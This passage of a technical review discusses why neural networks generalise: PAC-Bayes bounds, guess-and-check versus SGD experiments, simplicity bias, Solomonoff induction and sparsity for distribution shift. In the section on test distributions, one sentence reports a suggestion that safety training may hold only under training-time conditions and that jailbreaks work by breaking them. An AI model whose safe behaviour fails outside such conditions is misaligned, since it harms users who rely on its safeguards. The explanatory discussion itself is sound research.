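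Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound that does not depend on the trained weights. It uses the probability p that a network with weights drawn at random from the prior fits the whole training sample. If Q is the prior restricted to the weights that fit, its divergence from the prior is ln(1/p). With 10,000 examples in two classes and p = e^(−1,000), the bound limits the risk to about 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the labels are coin tosses, p averages 2^(−10,000), because the probabilities of the 2^10,000 possible labellings add up to 1. The limit is then typically 59 per cent or more, which is above the 50 per cent risk of guessing.

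On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was close to the actual errors, ranked the three data sets correctly and fell at about the right rate as the amount of data grew. However, Zhang and Louis had to estimate p with a Gaussian process, which treats the network as infinitely wide and leaves out feature learning. The guarantee covers a predictor drawn at random from those that fit the sample, not the network that SGD finds. Because p depends only on the architecture, the distribution of random weights and the data, the bound cannot reflect any benefit from the optimiser.

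## Does the useful bias come from the optimiser or from the architecture?

The last of the PAC-Bayes bounds above came close to the true errors of several networks although it ignored the optimiser. Definitions such as data-algorithm compatibility fix the whole training procedure without identifying which part of it matters. One explanation of why trained networks generalise is that most parameter settings that fit the sample generalise badly, but SGD finds the rare good ones. The rival explanation, the **volume hypothesis**, is that good settings take up most of the space of perfect fits, so almost any way of finding a perfect fit would work. The useful bias would then come from the architecture, which determines the function that each setting computes.

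The hypothesis concerns the total volume of the good regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each region may be small as long as there are many of them.

### Training without randomness

Each SGD step uses a random batch, and many theorists thought that the resulting noise guided training towards good solutions. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set as one batch. With the usual SGD settings, this gave accuracy 20 points lower than SGD did. But full-batch training took only one step per pass through the data, and it also did not fit the training set well. Geiping and colleagues then changed the procedure in stages.

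| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled step sizes | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty imitates a known side effect of SGD. With step size η, SGD behaves roughly like gradient descent on the loss plus η/4 times the squared length of the gradient on each batch, averaged over batches. The gradient on the whole sample can be zero because the batch gradients cancel, but the penalty favours weights at which each batch gradient is small too. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81 per cent, as expected if SGD already has this effect.

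These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. When Geiping and colleagues used ten fixed altered copies of each image instead, the starting weights were the only random part of training, and accuracy was still 95.11 per cent. SGD reached 95.20 per cent on the same copies.

Random batches are therefore unnecessary, at least for this task, but the training procedure still affected test error. With the capped gradient and no penalty, the network's test error was about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent with SGD, even though it reached about the same training loss.

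### Guessing until the network fits

Training without gradients tests the volume hypothesis more directly. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used *guess and check*, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Coin tosses would match 32 two-class labels about once in four billion attempts, so the method works only for tiny samples. The experiments used 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that the optimiser's bias is secondary.

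Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this tie was due to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, including the starting weights for SGD. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary. SGD then practically stops, with the boundary still close to the images.

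Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from large weights, its average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. With starting weights scaled in the standard way, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not improve, because multiplying all the weights of a layer in these ReLU networks by a positive constant leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the sample, and it improved almost all of them. So on samples this small, few of the networks that fit the sample perfectly are as good as those SGD finds.

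Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks, using three architectures. With SGD, wider networks did better and their boundaries lay further from the training images, but width made almost no difference to guessed networks. Extra layers consistently made guessed networks worse, and either harmed networks trained with SGD or made no difference to them. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they expect depth to help when there is more data.

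Width does not seem to help by adding better functions to the class. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so good weights exist even at that width, but SGD did not find them from the small samples.

### Ten thousand training images

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison with 10,000 MNIST images, labelled odd or even. Guessing networks at random until one fits that many images is infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process to approximate the random networks that fit. This approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They compared a million samples from it with a million from SGD on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

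To compare functions, they recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. A labelling chosen at random from the 2^100 possibilities would have about a 10^(−25) chance of making three errors or fewer. SGD made 1.88 errors on average, and the Gaussian process made 1.61. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process samples.

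Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the architecture and that the optimiser has only second-order effects. For example, when they trained with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, well past a perfect fit, the average error was 1.53 per cent. They also found a reasonable correlation for a recurrent network trained on 45,000 film reviews.

Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. The main experiment also differed from guess and check in that the Gaussian process treated the labels as numerical targets of −1 and +1, whereas a guessed network only had to put each example on the correct side of the boundary. The stricter condition rules out fits that barely classify the training images correctly, which may partly explain why the random networks did so well.

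### What untrained networks compute

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the architecture's bias in untrained networks. They drew random weights, computed each network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured the resulting function's complexity in three ways: the frequencies of the waves that make it up, the degrees of the polynomials that approximate it, and how well its values compress.

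Almost all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight magnitude. When Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with tanh, Gaussian or sine functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight magnitude. Width had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler, and multiplying activations together made them more complex. The choice of activation function had similar effects on the text an untrained GPT-2 produced.

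As a control, Teney and colleagues built a network that, with random weights, computes functions in which every frequency has the same average strength. These functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was practically useless on new data, so gradient descent does not supply a useful bias for every architecture.

The architecture's bias also has to suit the task. In another experiment, networks had to decide whether a sum of integers left a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. The smaller M is, the more often the label changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the experimenters had tuned the scale of the activations.

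Teney and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a further bias from gradient descent, which can reach complex functions even if random weights almost never produce them.

### Why a random perfect fit can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess and check generalises if a small enough network, called the teacher, could have produced the labels. They call the larger random network the student. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher.

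Imagine that we list random students before seeing the data. Guess and check takes the first one on the list that fits the sample. A copy of the teacher fits every sample, and one usually turns up within the first 1/p or so entries. The search therefore chooses from roughly 1/p functions fixed in advance, and the bound for finite classes applies. Allowing for the random length of the search, the risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

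(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

A wide student can copy a small teacher in many ways, so p is larger than one might expect. Suppose there are 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 5 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The student copies the teacher if five of its units have the teacher's weights and the other 995 have output weights of zero. The 99,500 input weights of those 995 units can take any values. Only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights need specific values, so p is at least 3^(−1,500). For an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 33,300 examples, while the finite-class bound for all possible students requires 2.2 million.

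Guess and check could need about 3^1,500 attempts here, so in practice we still need an optimiser to find a fit. The theorem implies that the share of bad solutions among the perfect fits shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. It does not cover the fit that SGD finds, but with a large enough sample SGD could do badly only by favouring a tiny part of the space.

The main assumption is that a small teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that the teacher could have only about 159,000 parameters to explain a ResNet-50's 25 per cent error on ImageNet. It would also have to label every image correctly, which no known network does.

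Random perfect fits can also fail where gradient descent succeeds. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices must match an unknown matrix that the learner has only partly measured. The failure occurs when the layers are wide compared with the depth. Each entry of the product is then a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave almost like independent Gaussian variables, so fitting some of them reveals little about the rest. Greater depth improves the random fits in this problem, but it harmed them in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The failure at large width is consistent with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, because the sample size in that theorem also grows with the student's width.

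### Steering a network to a bad fit

A network can fit one set of images perfectly and still generalise badly. If it can memorise 50,000 random labels, it can also learn correct labels for 25,000 images and wrong labels for another 25,000, and so misclassify the whole second half.

Gradient descent can find a bad solution even if it finishes by training only on correct labels. In 2020 Shengchao Liu, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Dimitris Achlioptas trained image classifiers on random labels and then on the true ones. Without explicit regularisers, SGD fit the true labels perfectly but generalised poorly. With regularisers, the first stage did no lasting harm. Under the volume hypothesis, a random perfect fit would rarely generalise this badly, so the experiment shows that the starting point can matter more than volume.

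The choice between ordinary optimisers usually matters less than the architecture. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training the same network with 11 gradient-based methods and 2 others. The results differed, but every method generalised far better than a linear model.

### Does more data close the gap?

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested that the experiments disagree because their sample sizes differ. They studied small convolutional networks in which every weight is −1 or +1, and estimated how many of the possible weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often. The walk therefore reaches perfect fits that blind guessing would never find, though some runs took more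 than three weeks.

The table shows the results for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | FashionMNIST, random fit | FashionMNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
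| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on FashionMNIST. Most of the other comparisons showed a similar trend, though in a few the gap widened again between 300 and 600 images. Full-batch training usually did at least as well as SGD, which is further evidence that the benefit does not come from random batches.

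A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy, so the ratio of their errors is also useful. On MNIST, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With 600 MNIST images, the architecture and the data are enough to reduce the error from 90 per cent, the rate for guessing, to 25 per cent, and gradient descent removes about half of the remaining error.

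Pakman and colleagues also describe experiments by Yang and colleagues (2026) that used larger training sets and ordinary weights. In many of these, typical networks with low training loss generalised as well as or better than carefully optimised ones, but in one case the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

For some targets, the gap would remain even with much more data, at least for infinitely wide random networks. These networks are Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel, so they need far more examples to learn staircase functions than SGD, which can change the features.

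None of these experiments settles the question for large language models. Guess and check requires a perfect fit, and these models do not fit their training text perfectly. A comparison would have to sample random networks with the same training loss as the trained model, and nobody has done this for a model that large.

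## Do the finer notions explain generalisation or only describe it?

A network's bias helps it generalise only if the functions it favours suit the data, whether the bias comes from the optimiser or the architecture. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that current accounts of overparameterised networks identify the functions that training tends to produce and describe them as simple, but do not show why those functions predict well.

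To explain a low error, a theory should give conditions that we can check before seeing the test result, and show why they lead to low error. The classical theory does this only partly. We can work out the VC dimension of a class in advance, and if it is small relative to the sample size, the generalisation gap is provably small, but the risk is low only if the class also suits the task.

The bare definition of data-algorithm compatibility fails this standard because it only restates that the excess risk vanishes. The spectral conditions for linear regression do better, since one can estimate a spectrum from unlabelled inputs. The kernel formulas of learning mechanics predict errors well, but they require estimates of the target's coefficients from labelled examples. None of these notions yet explains why real data should meet the favourable conditions.

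### A flexible class with a soft preference

In a 2025 position paper, Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that existing theory can already explain deep learning. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, his recipe combines a very flexible class of functions, a loss that requires a close fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. Wilson measures simplicity by **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

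The preference is soft because it rules nothing out. A learner that prefers straight lines can still fit a curve if the data require one, whereas a learner restricted to straight lines fails when the true relation is curved. On this view the random-label experiments are unsurprising. The class contains functions that fit random labels, but they all have long descriptions, while a function with a much shorter description fits the true labels. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had reproduced the experiments in 2020 with Gaussian processes, which can also fit random labels but strongly favour simple functions. A description-length bound distinguishes the two kinds of label because it is small when a function with a short description fits the sample and vacuous when the description is very long.

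There is evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks have an inductive bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. The untrained ReLU networks in *Neural Redshift* also computed mostly simple functions. Experimenters can look for this bias before they know any test result, so the account meets half of the standard.

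It is less clear why a short function should fit photographs at all. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a trade-off between overfitting and underfitting, and no known method provably prevents both. A small class of functions provably prevents overfitting, but it may contain none that fits the data. If the learner instead has a soft preference over all functions, some function will fit, but overfitting is prevented only if the preference happens to suit the problem.

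### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed meaning. In the classical theory it describes a class of functions, and a theorem connects the class's low capacity to a small gap without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer accounts it describes a single function, which may have a small norm, vary smoothly or have a short program. They know of no comparable theorem about single functions.

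A class of functions with short descriptions is always small, because there are few short descriptions. But a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions, like the rectangles whose answers we reversed in a complicated pattern.

The same is true of bounds that appear to favour small weights. The usual bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear rules is proportional to the length of the longest weight vector in the class. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this is an artefact of the proof. Rademacher complexity is the average, over random signs σᵢ, of the largest value that

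(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ)) / m

takes for any h in the class. If we add the same function f to every h, the sum gains a term that depends only on f and the signs, and that term averages to zero. The complexity therefore stays the same. In the linear case, weights within a distance of 1 from zero form a class exactly as complex as weights within a distance of 1 from a vector of length 1,000. The theorem rewards a learner for committing in advance to a small region, wherever that region is.

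Description-length bounds give each function its own guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this doesn't supply the missing theorem, because the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The proof supports their objection, since the union bound would work just as well for any other list of equally many functions chosen before seeing the data.

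The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. A network that takes 1,000 bits in one file format may take 200,000 in another, so one format can give an informative bound and the other a vacuous one, although both bounds are correct. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any probability distribution over functions can be interpreted as a preference for simplicity, because some code describes a function of probability P in about log₂(1/P) bits.

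Wilson's bounds still hold, and the classical theory also needs a suitable hypothesis class. But a low VC dimension guarantees a small gap between training and test error whatever the data, whereas a description-length bound is small only if training finds a short function. Wilson's account therefore explains low error only if short functions fit real photographs and text, and why they would fit still needs to be explained.

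### Three ways to justify the preference

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to supply one. The boldest is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. If we cite the success of machine learning as evidence for it, we cannot also use it to explain that success.

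Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they decide what to measure, which categories to use and what to include in a dataset. An image classifier receives only raw colour values, but the way people collect and sort the images may still leave simple patterns for it to find. This is less plausible for text from the internet, since people do little more than mark it as language.

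The most modest option is to justify a preference separately for each kind of data. Damien Teney and others argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This option is the easiest of the three to test, but Sterkenburg and colleagues call it something of a retreat because it gives up the generality of the classical theory.

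### The statistics of photographs

Two philosophers of science, Batterman and Woodward (2025), give the most developed version of this local approach in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They argue that classical theory fails to explain image classification because it allows the data to have any distribution, whereas photographs have a particular structure.

Part of their evidence comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how strongly the contrast varies at each spatial frequency k, where finer detail has a higher frequency. The strength fell as 1/k^(2 − η), with η = 0.19. Such a power law has no characteristic scale. When they averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, the distribution of contrast kept its shape. Turning every pixel black or white changed η only to 0.20.

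Ruderman traced the pattern to the presence of objects. Two pixels on the same object usually have similar brightness, while two on different objects often do not. If P(x) is the probability that pixels a distance x apart lie on the same object, their average squared difference in brightness is

D(x) = P(x) D_same + (1 − P(x)) D_different.

Objects appear in all sizes because they differ in actual size and in distance from the camera. In Ruderman's model, P(x) therefore follows a power law, and so do the correlations between pixels.

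Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found a related regularity in MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets. After roughly the first ten eigenvalues of the pixels' covariance matrix, the next ones fall as i^(−1 − α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank and α is at most ½. The theory of linear regression depends on spectra of this kind. If the power law held for all the eigenvalues, then by the formula of Mallinar and colleagues, the minimum-norm linear model that fits the training data perfectly would have an excess risk of ασ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is at most half that variance, so overfitting would be tempered rather than catastrophic.

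Correlations between pairs of pixels can show where one object ends and another begins, but Batterman and Woodward argue that telling cats from dogs takes correlations among three or more pixels. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they turned the MNIST digits black and white and calculated how often pixels at given offsets are all white. Maps of these frequencies for three pixels distinguished digits such as 4 and 7 better than maps for two. They also cite experiments by Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt with imitation CIFAR images that matched only some of the originals' statistics. The results suggest that networks first use averages, then correlations between pairs, and later higher-order correlations.

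Batterman and Woodward argue that the different outcomes for true and random labels must depend on the data, because the network prefers small-norm functions in both cases. This is their reply to a critic who might say that the explanation is still about the network, since that preference amounts to a smaller effective class.

That reply also shows that the explanation must rest on correlations that differ between classes. The random-label experiments changed only the labels, so the power law and the correlations between pixels stayed the same. With random labels, however, the images marked "cat" have the same statistics as those marked "truck", apart from chance differences. The evidence that correlations differ between classes comes mainly from the digit maps and the experiments with imitation images.

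Batterman and Woodward also conjecture that SGD suits images because it favours smooth functions and brightness varies smoothly within objects. This conjecture needs a further argument, because brightness is a function of position within one photograph, while a classifier is a function on the space of all photographs, and smoothness in one does not imply smoothness in the other.

Their account makes the testable prediction that networks should do worse on data without this structure. Tables are a good test, because columns such as age and occupation lack the kind of correlation found between neighbouring pixels. On tables, deep networks tend to do worse than methods based on decision trees, as predicted. The account still lacks a way to calculate an error rate from the correlations in a dataset.

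### Why past success cannot justify a bias

A practitioner might defend a bias by pointing out that it has worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this defence already assumes a bias. They illustrate the problem with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). There are 19^16 functions that fit, split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

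Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But another function also fits all three observations:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where we keep only the remainder after division by 19. It gives f(0) = 9.

Class size does not distinguish f₁ from f₂, because each belongs to a class of 361 functions, compared with 130,321 cubic polynomials. The class for f₁ is the functions a₁x + a₀, and the class for f₂ is the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The bound for finite classes gives both small classes the same guarantee on the gap, but only one of them can contain a good predictor. If f₁ is the true function, every member of the cubic class differs from it by a cubic polynomial, which is zero on at most three inputs, so every member is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs. If f₂ is the true function, the linear class fails in the same way.

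The theory of finite classes does not distinguish the cubic class from the linear one, even though the cubic class looks contrived because we chose its first two terms to suit f₂. Experience with earlier tasks does not help either, because the no-free-lunch counting also applies to sequences of tasks. Even if f(x) = x was correct in ten earlier tasks, the answer to the eleventh could be any of the 19^19 possible functions.

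Evolution has the same problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which each creature computes one function and dies if it gets an input wrong. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three numbers. If every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right. Selection leads to better predictions only if some functions were more common than others at the start, as they might be if simple molecular circuits form more easily than complicated ones.

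### Solomonoff induction from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore look for a bias they can defend without assuming anything about the world. They start from **Solomonoff induction**, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by averaging the predictions of all programs, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of about 2^(−ℓ).

Log loss measures how well a predictor does. It is the sum of log₂(1/p) over all the bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. If a program of ℓ bits gives the whole sequence probability ν, the weighted average gives the sequence at least 2^(−ℓ)ν, so the average's total loss is at most ℓ bits higher than the program's. For a program of 1,000 bits and a sequence of a million, the extra loss is at most 0.001 bits per prediction, whatever the sequence is.

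Program length depends on the programming language, so the earlier objection applies here too. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the computer access to all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's *information vantage point*, q. A program is then short if the learner can easily access the information the program needs. For example, a short command to download *Hamlet* can replace its long text. If the learner knows several programming languages, q contains them all, and choosing one takes only a few bits.

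Let M_q be Solomonoff induction with access to q. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for every sequence x and every rival predictor p,

loss of M_q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + a constant.

The left-hand side is the *regret* of M_q. On the right, I_q(p : x) is roughly the number of bits by which the rival's code shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. A rival can therefore do much better than M_q only if its code contains information about x that the learner lacks, such as a copy of the test answers. They also prove that a short procedure working from q, even with random numbers, cannot be expected to produce such a code.

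In the example with 19 numbers, a short program can select f₁ when given only f(4) = 4. A program that selects f₂ before it is given all three observations would have to contain information equivalent to the missing ones. This is a reason to prefer f₁ that does not depend on whether f₁ has worked before.

The guarantee is only comparative. M_q may predict badly, in which case no predictor within the learner's reach would do much better. The theorem thus helps to justify a bias, but it does not explain why the error of a particular image classifier is 4 per cent and not 40. There are other limits:

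- No computer can run M_q, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever produce its next bit.
- The constant depends on the reference computer. With an unusual enough choice, Solomonoff induction can have any preferences at all among sequences of a given length, though Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a sensible choice keeps the constant small.
- The theorem covers only the log loss. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence on which M_q gets every bit wrong, although either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

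The connection with neural networks is also tentative. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem that random wide networks often compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs in some ways. Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. But it is unknown whether ordinary networks are biased towards short programs in general, or how training affects any such bias.

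### When the test distribution changes

PAC learning and most of its refinements assume that new examples come from the training distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The correct rule fits these photographs, but so does a rule that gives the correct answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise. If the pixel is yellow in every new photograph, the second rule is always wrong, and no number of training photographs with a red pixel could have ruled it out.

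The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the invented word *grue*. In the version used by Aaronson and colleagues, grue means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version for AI safety, in which a model trained to respond safely may have learned to do so only under some condition that happened to hold throughout training. They suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by breaking such a condition.

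Aaronson and colleagues conclude that we can fix the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class, and success will still depend on which functions the learner favours by default. They propose a default for *sparse* functions, which use at most k of the n available features. Suppose the true function f is k-sparse, and let d be the largest VC dimension of the allowed functions on any k features. They prove that a sample of size

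m ≥ C × ((d + k log n)/ε) × log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant, is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed k-sparse function h that fits the sample has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features that h or f uses. All other features may change in any way.

The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features they use, so they disagree equally often under the training and test distributions. The classical bound for the training distribution therefore also holds for the test distribution. The bound includes the term k log n because the learner doesn't know which features matter. This term only doubles when the number of features rises from a thousand to a million.

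The features that h uses must be included. In the red-pixel example, the bad rule uses a feature whose distribution changes, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it. With unlabelled test inputs, one can check whether the features used by h have changed, but one cannot check those used by f without knowing what they are.

The choice of features also brings back the problem of language. Suppose the features are the date and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Green" then depends on one feature and "grue" on two. Now replace the kind of stone with a feature that matches it before 2030 and is reversed afterwards. Then "grue" depends on one feature and "green" on two. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes divided into privileged features, such as sight and hearing. They also extend their theorem to functions of a few linear combinations of features, which makes it independent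 of the choice of axes. But the change of features that favours "grue" is not linear, so the extension does not rule it out.

In an experiment, they trained a linear classifier on census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on other people in California and on people in Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns of data the classifier used. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on people above and below the $50,000 threshold.

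| Columns used, on average | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Using 702 columns instead of 102 barely changed performance in California but lowered it by 9.5 points in Texas, so a validation set from California would not have revealed the drop. The sparsest classifier was not the best, because it left out useful columns. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association, not as a test of their theorem. They found that the less sparse classifiers used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. But they compared the columns one at a time, and the theorem requires the relevant features to have the same joint distribution.
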